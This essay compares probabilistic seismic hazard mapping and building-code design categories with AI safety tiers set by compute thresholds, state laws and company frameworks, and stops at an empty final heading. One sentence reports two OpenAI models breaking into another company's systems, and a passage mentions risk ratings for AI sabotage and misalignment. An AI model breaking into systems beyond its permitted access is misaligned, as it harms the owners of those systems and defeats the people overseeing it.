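# Setting AI safety tiers from explicit probabilities, on the model of seismic hazard maps

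## How seismic codes turn probabilities into building requirements

Seismic building codes sort buildings into classes, each with its own rules for design and construction. They assign these classes using published estimates of how likely the ground is to shake at a given strength. Rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also sort models into classes, or tiers, by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do in tests, but no published probability of harm determines where those tiers begin. Whether one could depends a good deal on how the seismic procedure works, including which of its numbers are estimated from earthquake data and which ones committees choose.

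In the United States, the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates how often each level of shaking will occur at each place. The Building Seismic Safety Council, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) funds, turns those estimates into recommended design rules. Carter and Yuan write in *Mitigate Seismic Risk through Earthquake Resistant Buildings* that the recommendations feed into ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for the loads a building has to withstand, and then into the International Building Code, which states and cities adopt. The current standard, ASCE 7-22, is based on FEMA's *NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions for New Buildings and Other Structures* (2020) and uses the 2018 USGS hazard model. The newest USGS model, from 2023, is a candidate for FEMA's 2026 recommendations, which should feed into ASCE 7-28 and then the 2030 building code, according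 to the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute's session notice *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*.

Earthquake engineers distinguish hazard from risk. Hazard is how often damaging shaking of a given strength is expected, without considering its effect on buildings. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, which depends on both the hazard and how well buildings withstand it. The codes were based on hazard until 2010, when they moved to risk.

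### Earthquake sources and their rates

The procedure starts with a list of places where earthquakes can begin and a yearly rate for every magnitude at each place. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2023) uses a catalogue of 66,272 earthquakes in the 48 contiguous states, the oldest from 1568. It excludes earthquakes caused by industry, mostly by pumping wastewater underground, because their rates can change within a few years.

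Small earthquakes are common, large ones are rare, and the proportion between them is surprisingly regular. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter expressed it in 1944 as

log₁₀ N(M) = a − bM

where N(M) is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region, a stands for how active the region is, and b for how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. A value of b near 1 is typical, and it means ten times fewer earthquakes for each step up in magnitude. A region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more should then have one a year of magnitude 6 or more, one a decade of magnitude 7 or more, and one a century of magnitude 8 or more. Most regions have no adequate record of the last kind. Seismologists fit the line to the many small events and read the rate of the few large ones from its far end.

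The line must end somewhere, because no fault is long enough to produce a magnitude 12 earthquake. The USGS team cut it off at a maximum magnitude, which they estimated from past earthquakes, physics and similar regions elsewhere. For earthquakes away from known faults, this maximum was usually close to 8. The team also left out earthquakes below magnitude 5, although they acknowledged that a magnitude 4 can do damage nearby.

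Faults provide a second line of evidence that does not depend on the catalogue. Geologists date old ruptures in trenches, and satellite positioning shows how fast the ground on either side of a fault is moving. If a fault slips 5 millimetres a year on average, and each of its large earthquakes moves it 2 metres, it must have one about every 400 years. The 2023 model includes about 1,000 fault sections in the western states and allows ruptures to jump from one fault to another, as happened in several recent earthquakes. This gives 580,000 possible ruptures in the West, each with its own yearly rate. In the central and eastern states, the faults move less than 0.2 millimetres a year, too slowly for this method to work well. Much of the evidence for large prehistoric earthquakes there is sand in the soil that past shaking turned to liquid.

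### From an earthquake to the shaking at a site

An earthquake's magnitude describes its size at the source, but the shaking at a building also depends on distance, the type of fault and the ground underneath. Ground-motion models predict this shaking from the magnitude and these other factors, usually as spectral acceleration. This is the peak acceleration, in units of g (the acceleration of gravity), of a simple oscillator with the same period as the building. The period is the time one full sway takes, and 0.2 seconds represents low, stiff buildings while one second represents taller, more flexible ones.

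No such model gives a single answer, because two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance commonly differ by a factor of two in the shaking they cause. Seismologists therefore predict a spread. They treat the logarithm of the shaking as a bell curve with mean μ, which depends on magnitude M, distance R and soil, and with standard deviation σ. The chance that the shaking A exceeds some level a in that earthquake is

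P(A > a | M, R) = 1 − Φ((ln a − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curves come mainly from recordings of past earthquakes. Instruments have caught very few large earthquakes at close range, so for Seattle and Los Angeles Petersen and colleagues also used computer simulations of ruptures that nobody has recorded.

### The hazard curve

In 1968 the engineer C. Allin Cornell showed how to put these pieces together. His method, now called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, goes through every source that could shake a site, every magnitude that source could produce and every distance at which the rupture could occur, and adds up the contributions:

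λ(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(A > a | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dm dr

Here νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes at source i, fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r) are the relative frequencies of its magnitudes and distances, and λ(a) is the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds a.

In an invented example, a site has two sources of earthquakes. A nearby fault produces a magnitude 7 once in 500 years, and each such earthquake has a 30% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.4 g. Smaller, scattered earthquakes occur once in 20 years, and each has a 1% chance of doing the same. The fault contributes 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006 exceedances a year and the scattered earthquakes contribute 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The total is 0.0011 a year, or about one in 900 years. Repeating the calculation for 0.1 g, 0.2 g and so on gives a rate for every level of shaking, and the graph of those rates is the hazard curve. Engineers can also break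 down the total to see which earthquakes contribute most, and here the fault contributes only slightly more than the scattered earthquakes.

A yearly rate becomes a probability over some longer period through the formula

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

where P is the exceedance probability, the chance that shaking exceeds the stated level at least once in t years. It holds if exceedances arrive independently at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Turned round, λ = −ln(1 − P) / t. For a 10% chance in 50 years, λ is 0.1054 / 50 = 0.00211 a year, and one divided by that rate, the return period, is 475 years. For a 2% chance in 50 years, λ is 0.0202 / 50 = 0.000404 a year, and the return period is 2,475 years. A return period is no timetable. The chance of at least one 475-year shaking within any given 475 years is 63%, and two can come in the same decade.

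Seismologists can estimate a rate of one in 2,475 years without records many times that long by multiplying the rate of earthquakes by the chance that each produces the shaking in question. For example, an earthquake that strikes every 500 years and has a one-in-five chance of producing that shaking would produce it once every 2,500 years on average, and neither factor takes 2,500 years of observation to estimate. Petersen and colleagues put the method's limits at return periods of about 475 and 10,000 years. At shorter return periods, aftershocks violate the assumption that earthquakes are independent. At longer ones, there is too little prehistoric evidence, unless someone studies the particular faults in as much detail as is usual for nuclear plants and large dams.

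### Logic trees and the weighing of expert opinion

Cornell's sum needs a value for each input, and seismologists often have several defensible ones. For example, one team might infer a fault's slip rate from trenches and another from satellite data, and get different values. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce. The scatter σ in the shaking is chance variation in the events themselves, and it goes inside the sum. Seismologists put disagreement between models into a logic tree. Each fork is a modelling question, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. Choosing one branch at every fork gives a complete hazard curve, whose weight is the product of the chosen branches' weights.

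The 2023 western fault model uses five alternative models of how the crust deforms, six relations between a rupture's size and its magnitude, five assumptions about the proportion of large ruptures, five about how readily ruptures jump between faults, and three about how closely to fit the trench data. Combining these gives 2,250 versions of the earthquake rates, before any ground-motion model is applied.

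Experts choose the weights on a logic tree's branches. For faults in the central and eastern states, Petersen and colleagues adopted logic trees from an elaborate study sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That study used formal expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. For the rest of the country, they describe a looser process based on consensus among project members, review panels and workshops, with more than 50 reviewers in all. The team generally gave branches equal weight unless one model had a clear advantage, in which case it used splits such as one-third to two-thirds.

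A panel scored the five deformation models on 15 measures and advised low weights for the two newest, mostly because of odd slip rates. Early calculations had also shown that a few outlying slip rates were moving the average hazard far more than they should. These results probably had some influence on the final weights, which were 32%, 32%, 26%, 8% and 2%. Checking weights against results is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it makes the weights less independent of the results than they appear in a diagram of the logic tree.

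Codes use the weighted mean of all the curves. A single extreme branch can shift this mean considerably. For example, a branch with a weight of only 2% but a rate ten times that of all the others raises the average rate by 18%. A tree's branches can also be too alike. The teams behind the main western ground-motion models worked from similar data and agreed on methods together, so their results were closer to one another than the state of knowledge justified. Petersen and colleagues widened the range by hand, but some reviewers thought their method needed more work.

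### Reading a map off the curves

USGS makes a hazard map from hazard curves, which it computes for hundreds of thousands of sites. To map the shaking that has a 2% probability of being exceeded in 50 years, it finds the point on each curve where the yearly rate is 0.000404 and reads off the shaking there. Contours join places with equal values. Every point on the map has the same exceedance probability, and only the strength of the shaking differs.

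The same hazard curves produce a different map for each probability chosen, and the maps differ greatly. Petersen and colleagues counted the people living where the mapped shaking reaches intensity VI on the Modified Mercalli scale, roughly the point at which damage begins. They found about 40 million on the map for a 50% chance in 50 years, 97 million on the map for 10%, and 233 million on the map for 2%. Each profession decides which probabilities to use. The American standard for assessing existing buildings uses return periods of 225, 975 and 2,475 years, while the railway engineers' rules go down to 100 years.

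### From mapped shaking to a Seismic Design Category

The designer of a new building looks up the shaking for the site and adjusts it for the soil, since soft ground amplifies many kinds of shaking. The code sorts soils by the average speed of shear waves in the top 30 metres, which is typically about 1,080 metres a second for class B (rock) and 150 for class E (soft clay). The adjusted shaking is the code's "risk-targeted maximum considered earthquake", and the design shaking is two-thirds of that.

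A building's Risk Category depends on its use. Category I covers minor buildings such as farm sheds, and Category II covers ordinary ones. Category III covers buildings whose failure would endanger many people or people less able to escape, and Category IV covers buildings a community needs after a disaster, such as hospitals and fire stations. The design shaking and the Risk Category together determine a Seismic Design Category from A to F. ideCAD's *Seismic Design Category (SDC) per ASCE 7-16 §11.6* lists the cut-offs in the 2016 standard, and FEMA maps for houses under the current standard use the same short-period boundaries for the lower categories.

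| Design shaking at 0.2 seconds | Design shaking at 1 second | Risk Category I, II or III | Risk Category IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.167 g | below 0.067 g | A | A |
| 0.167 to 0.33 g | 0.067 to 0.133 g | B | C |
| 0.33 to 0.50 g | 0.133 to 0.20 g | C | D |
| 0.50 g or more | 0.20 g or more | D | D |

If the two columns of shaking give different categories, the more severe one applies. *Seismic Design Category (Section 11.6)*, from the software company Bentley, gives a separate rule for the top two categories, E and F. If the mapped one-second shaking, before the reduction by a third, is 0.75 g or more, a building in Risk Categories I to III goes into E and one in Risk Category IV goes into F.

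The 2024 design manual of the Structural Engineers Association of California (SEAOC) gives a worked example of two buildings at a private school, on ground with a mapped one-second value of exactly 0.75 g. The classroom wing is in Risk Category III because it holds more than 250 people, and the gymnasium is in Risk Category IV because it doubles as an emergency shelter. Under the rule just given, the classrooms fall into Seismic Design Category E and the gymnasium into F, although the same earthquakes threaten both. The engineer also multiplies the design forces by 1.25 for the classrooms and by 1.5 for the gymnasium.

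Category A has no seismic design requirements, and obligations build up through the later letters. From C upwards, the owner must commission a geotechnical report. From D upwards, that report must cover more, the rules forbid certain irregular shapes, and a structure that lacks simple back-up paths for its loads must resist 30% greater forces. In E and F, an owner may not build where a known active fault could break the surface. The category also determines which structural systems are allowed, how to brace pipes and ceilings, and how closely inspectors must watch the work. It used to limit which methods of analysis engineers could use, until FEMA dropped that restriction in its 2020 recommendations.

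According to FEMA's summary of the code, USGS science determines the ground motion, the ground motion determines the required strength of the frame, and the category determines the detailing. Strength therefore rises smoothly with the expected shaking, while detailing, permitted systems and inspection go up in steps. Two ordinary buildings just on either side of the 0.50 g line need almost the same strength, but one falls in category C and the other in D, so their owners face noticeably different rules.

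### From the chance of shaking to the chance of collapse

American design maps before 1997 started from the level of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Engineers objected that this gave too little protection in the central and eastern states, where large earthquakes are rare but do happen, and the 1997 maps moved to 2% in 50 years for most of the country. Both generations of maps use uniform hazard, meaning that engineers everywhere design for shaking with the same probability of being exceeded. In *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007) showed why buildings designed this way can still have different chances of collapse in different places.

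Uniform hazard would give uniform safety if every building collapsed the moment the shaking passed the mapped value and never before. Real buildings are less obliging. Two buildings of the same design differ in materials and workmanship, and two earthquakes with the same spectral acceleration differ in everything else about their motion. A fragility curve describes this. It gives the probability of collapse for each level of shaking, usually in the form

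P(collapse | a) = Φ(ln(a / m) / β)

where m is the median capacity, the shaking that would bring down half of such buildings, and β measures the spread around it. Luco and colleagues relied on computer analyses of model buildings that met the code, which suggested a chance of collapse of about 10% at the mapped shaking. For β they used 0.8.

A building with an uncertain breaking point may fall in shaking well below the mapped level, which is frequent, or survive shaking far above it, which is rare. How much these possibilities add to the yearly rate of collapse depends on the whole hazard curve, and the maps used only one point on it. The calculation takes every possible capacity c, reads from the hazard curve H the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds c, weights that rate by the relative likelihood f(c) that the building has that capacity, and adds up:

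λc = ∫ H(c) f(c) dc

This is the collapse integral, or risk integral, and λc is the yearly rate of collapse. In general a computer has to evaluate it. There is a shortcut if the hazard curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, H(c) = k₀c⁻ᵏ, where k is the slope. The integral is then k₀ times the average of c⁻ᵏ over the possible capacities. When capacity follows the lognormal fragility curve above, that average is m⁻ᵏ exp(k²β²/2), so

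λc = H(m) · exp(k²β²/2)

The first factor is the rate at which shaking exceeds the median capacity. The second accounts for uncertainty in the capacity. It equals 1 when β is zero and grows quickly with the slope and β.

Take a site where k is 3 and the design level is the 2,475-year shaking, with a yearly rate of 0.000404. Let the building have a 10% chance of collapse at that shaking, and set β at 0.6, the value that ASCE 7 adopted in place of 0.8. Ten per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so the median capacity is exp(1.28 × 0.6) = 2.16 times the design shaking. With a slope of 3, shaking that strong is 2.16³, or about ten, times rarer than the design shaking, which gives H(m) = 0.0000402 a year, or once in about 25,000 years. The correction is exp(9 × 0.36 / 2) = exp(1.62) = 5.05. Multiplying the two gives a collapse rate of 0.000203 a year,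 and over 50 years

1 − exp(−0.000203 × 50) ≈ 1.0%

A building of median strength would withstand 25,000 years of earthquakes, but the expected interval between collapses is only about 4,900 years because weaker buildings can collapse in shaking that is not especially rare.

With a steeper slope of 4 and everything else the same, the answer is 1.65% in 50 years. With a slope of 2 it is 0.89%. So two towns with identical values on the 2%-in-50-years map can have quite different chances of collapse. Luco and colleagues worked through two real sites, with β at 0.8 and the full USGS curves:

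| | San Francisco Bay Area site | Memphis area site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaking with a 2% chance in 50 years | 1.38 g | 1.29 g |
| Chance of collapse in 50 years if designed for it | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Design shaking for a 1% chance of collapse | 1.44 g | 1.04 g |
| Change | × 1.04 | × 0.81 |

Across the country, they found that collapse probabilities differed by almost a factor of four. The Memphis figure also shows where the straight-line shortcut fails. If a building has a 10% chance of collapse at the 2%-in-50-years shaking, a straight hazard curve of any slope gives a collapse probability of at least about 0.89%. Real curves bend downwards, so the straight line overstates the rate of collapse from shaking both weaker and stronger than the design level.

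Risk-targeted design, which entered the standard with ASCE 7-10, holds the chance of collapse constant and lets the design shaking vary from site to site. The proposed target was a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, near the average for the western states under the maps then in use. *Development of Risk-Targeted Earthquake Ground Motions for use in ASCE 7* (Luco, 2011) describes the calculation for a single site. The engineer guesses a design shaking and draws the fragility curve that has a 10% chance of collapse at that shaking and a β of 0.6. The engineer then combines this curve with the site's hazard curve to compute the chance of collapse in 50 years, and adjusts the guess until the result is 1%.

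The new values were within 15% of the old ones in most places, but they fell by as much as 30% near New Madrid, Missouri, and Charleston, South Carolina. The short-period design value for Memphis on ordinary firm soil fell from 0.93 g to 0.74 g. The return period of the mapped shaking began to vary by location. For one-second shaking, it became about 1,700 years in Memphis and 2,100 years in New York, each corresponding to a 1% chance of collapse. The chance of collapse is higher close to very active faults, where a cap based on a single characteristic earthquake replaces the probabilistic value.

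For ordinary buildings, FEMA's 2020 recommendations kept the 10% conditional probability of collapse at the mapped shaking and the 1% probability of collapse in 50 years. The conditional probability should fall to 5% for Risk Category III and 2.5% for Risk Category IV, mainly because those buildings are designed for larger forces. For these two categories, the recommendations give the 50-year probability only as "less than 1%", because the exact figure depends on the shape of the local hazard curve.

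### Which links are measured, modelled and chosen

Instruments and field geology supply the earthquake catalogue, recorded ground motions, crustal movements and the speed of seismic waves in soil. These are measurements with the usual errors, and another team could repeat most of them. Data are scarcer for larger earthquakes. The catalogue contains tens of thousands of small earthquakes but only a handful of the kind that governs building design.

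The hazard curve is itself a fairly uncertain model. Petersen and colleagues traced the spread of results through the logic tree at a few cities and found that the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 2%-in-50-years shaking differ by a factor of two or three. They add that a fuller tree might widen the range. The uncertainty is much larger when expressed as a rate, because with a slope of 3, shaking twice as strong occurs one-eighth as often. The 1% in 50 years is calculated from the mean curve, and the true chance at any one site could be several times higher or lower.

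Fragility is also modelled, and on less evidence, because few modern buildings have experienced their design earthquake and fewer have collapsed in it. The maps use one generic fragility curve for every structural type in every region. Liel, Luco and colleagues (2015) report in *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* that this may be unsafe in places unlike those behind the generic curve, such as coasts where one tectonic plate dives under another and sites next to a fault, where the motion can arrive as a single violent pulse. The actual risk at such sites may therefore differ from the uniform risk the maps are meant to achieve. In the commentary to ASCE 7, as ideCAD reproduces it in *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, the reliability figures for buildings are also described as "notional values" that express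 the committee's intent and that neither experience nor deep analysis has validated.

Seismology cannot supply some of the numbers, including the 50-year period and the 1%. FEMA's *2020 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions* (2021), a volume of design examples, acknowledges that 1% in 50 years is a higher failure rate than engineers accept for wind or snow, and attributes the difference to the cost of achieving a lower one. The factor of two-thirds comes from a judgement, "based on experience", that buildings have a margin of at least 1.5 against collapse. The branch weights are partly modelled and partly chosen. They represent what experts believe, but a different panel would have settled on somewhat different weights.

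The boundaries between the Seismic Design Categories are also chosen. Probability determines only the shaking that the designer compares with them, so the seismic model offers less help in setting boundaries than its reputation suggests. The cut-offs of 0.167, 0.33 and 0.50 g are simple fractions of g and were not calculated from a collapse rate. The lowest has some physical basis, since FEMA describes Category A as sites where even the maximum considered shaking is less than half of what has damaged structures in past earthquakes. When a building's design shaking passes 0.50 g, it moves from C to D and must meet different rules, although the stated chance of collapse for an ordinary building is 1% in 50 years in both categories.

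## What AI safety tiers are based on now

People chose the boundaries between AI safety tiers, as they did those between Seismic Design Categories. Legislators have set boundaries at round numbers of arithmetic operations, sometimes combined with a revenue test. The companies that build the most capable models use written descriptions of what a model can do. No legislature or company has published a probability of harm that determines its boundaries, although some have come closer than others.

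### The European Union's line at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". A model is in this upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the total used in training is the model's training compute.

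Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will cross it, and may contest the presumption by arguing that their model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model that is below the threshold in the upper tier, based on criteria that include its benchmark results, its training data and how many businesses use it. Developers of upper-tier models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

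Legislators justified the threshold in the Act's preamble by saying that training compute was a fair approximation of capability at the time. When they agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission explained that it would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the day, and that nobody yet understood well enough what models above it could do. That lack of understanding is a sensible reason to examine those models more closely, but this reasoning includes no estimate of how often they would cause harm, or how much more often than models below the threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

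### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. A company that has trained such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

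California requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new frontier model when releasing it, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, which "describes how the developer approaches specified high-risk situations", according to another Assembly summary. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Nearly all of these requirements are for disclosure, whereas a higher Seismic Design Category changes what an owner may build. California sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

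SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition specifies the level of loss, as an exceedance probability would, but it puts no number on the likelihood and gives no time period. One developer could treat a chance of one in a thousand per year as material while another set the threshold at one in ten, and both would be consistent with the text.

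The figure of 10²⁶ goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models above it to report to the federal government. No publicly known model had reached it then. State Senator Scott Wiener used the same figure in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), Wiener presented the new bill as a requirement for the largest AI companies. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test for which companies counted as large and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

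Seismic committees also bargain over cut-offs, but when they move one, anyone can use the hazard maps to work out what shaking the newly exempt buildings will face. Nobody could work out the risk from the AI developers that the higher revenue test exempted.

Supporters of the law have a good reason not to start from a probability. They lack the evidence for one and want the law to produce it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose what they know and letting the state check it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by academics Newsom had convened. They preferred training compute to other measures of cost for setting thresholds, but advised combining it with other criteria.

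Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives a similar account of why Anthropic, the AI company he heads, backed transparency laws in 2025. He says it was unclear what form the risks would take, and that detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. On this view, a misplaced threshold does limited damage because it only determines who has to disclose.

The evidence is slow to reach outsiders, though. According to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53, incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, starts publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027, so people outside the government could not have used the reports to estimate a rate of AI incidents in the law's first year.

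New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends that approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Agreement among states makes compliance simpler, but it isn't further evidence for the compute threshold, since New York took the number from the same source as California.

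### Company tiers based on capability

Anthropic modeled the AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Level 3 meant stricter protection against theft of the model and extra filters on dangerous requests. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, gives more weight to regular reports in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models.

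The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after two of its models had broken into another company's systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

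Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The levels for weapons and cyberattacks refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", the closest any of the three frameworks comes to a probability. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, added up. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would add 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year. This is marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what would have happened without it. Google DeepMind gives no such figures for its thresholds.

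All three companies set thresholds by threat modelling. Their staff and outside experts describe a route to severe harm, identify what currently stops most people from completing it, and set the threshold where a model would get them past that obstacle. For a biological weapon, the obstacle might be practical laboratory skill. This method relates much more directly to hazard than a count of operations does, because it starts from harm a model could cause.

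It still leaves out most of the information needed to estimate a rate. How often a capable model leads to an attack also depends on how many people would try, how many of them would use that model, and how often they would fail at the remaining steps. Two companies could agree on the exact wording of a threshold while their estimates of the resulting harm differed by a factor of a thousand. Some researchers would instead derive capability thresholds from a stated limit on risk, but none of the three companies has published such a derivation.

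### Ratings in words and the EU Code's criteria

Companies do judge likelihood after a model has reached a threshold, but generally in words. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through sabotage as very low but not completely negligible. In a later report, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as of July 2026 as "low". The evaluation group METR has since reviewed that rating. The second rating sounds worse than the first, but readers cannot tell by how much, or whether part of the difference comes from a change in what Anthropic was rating.

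A "low" risk can mean very different probabilities depending on who rates it. An engineer could reasonably use the word for the target for ordinary American buildings, a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, which is about one in 5,000 a year. A safety official might use it for one in a million, and an executive for one in fifty. Verbal ratings also usually have no period attached, and nobody can add up the "low" risks of several models or companies to find the total risk to the public.

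The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, goes further than any of the laws or company frameworks. It is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter commits them to several steps for each systemic risk:

- They estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm.
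- They define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.
- They explain how the tiers determine whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin.

The Code's procedure resembles the seismic one in outline, with an estimate, a criterion and a decision that depends on both. But the Code does not require a numerical probability of harm. Developers may express the probability as a percentage range or with a word such as "unlikely". The tiers must be measurable, but developers can define them by test scores alone, and adding risk estimates is optional. Each developer also chooses its own criterion for acceptable risk, whereas American building codes set one target for ordinary buildings.

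Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The risk does depend on their choices, just as an office block's chance of collapse depends heavily on how its engineer designed it. The building code states a target for that chance partly to make the engineer design the building well. Amodei's objection rules out treating the probability of an AI disaster as a constant, but that probability can still be estimated for a given model with given safeguards.

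### The case for counting operations

Compute has practical advantages that capability tests cannot match. A developer can calculate it beforehand with one multiplication. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's line and below California's. Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate, because the model also has to generate the text it learns from.

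An inspector can make a second estimate from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days (2.6 million seconds), each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40% of the time. The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or just over 10²⁵ operations. The inspector could compare this with the formula's result and notice a large discrepancy without using the model.

A compute threshold can also be applied before training begins. A developer has to choose the model's size, data and chips in advance, so it knows then whether the model will cross the threshold, and regulators can ask for security measures before there is a model to steal. A capability test has to wait until there is something to test, and its result can change when testers find a better way of prompting the model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts nearly all university groups and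 small firms without anyone having to examine them. These are strong reasons to use compute as a first filter for picking out the models that deserve a closer look.

Training compute is much weaker as a measure of hazard. Like an earthquake's magnitude, it describes the size of the source. Seismologists use ground-motion models to estimate the shaking at a site from the magnitude. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a model's skill at predicting text improves with compute, but nobody has a comparable curve from compute to harm. Without one, a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations can only rank models, and it works only as long as models with more compute are generally more dangerous.

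### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

That assumption became harder to defend in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many used considerably less and that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers most of the models, not all. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the largest, may well have used more.

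If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the duties that apply on release cover only frontier models, so most of the year's Claude models would be exempt. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, but a less willing developer with equally capable models could choose not to. The EU's presumption probably still covers many of these models, because its threshold is ten times lower.

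Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 is much less capable than the leading Claude models of late 2026, yet California's compute threshold puts it in the higher tier, as a frontier model, and leaves many of those Claude models in the lower one. This is a more serious fault than the few misses expected of any filter that generally sorts models by capability.

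backslashN sees bad news for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Some developers have been looking at a different measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures.

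Loss measures what the compute achieved, so it immediately reflects a more efficient training method. But as Kaplan explains, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so two models with equal loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Pachocki's limits, like the legal ones, would be based on a measurement of the model and would need a further argument to connect that measurement to harm.

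### The dispute over a 10²⁵ line

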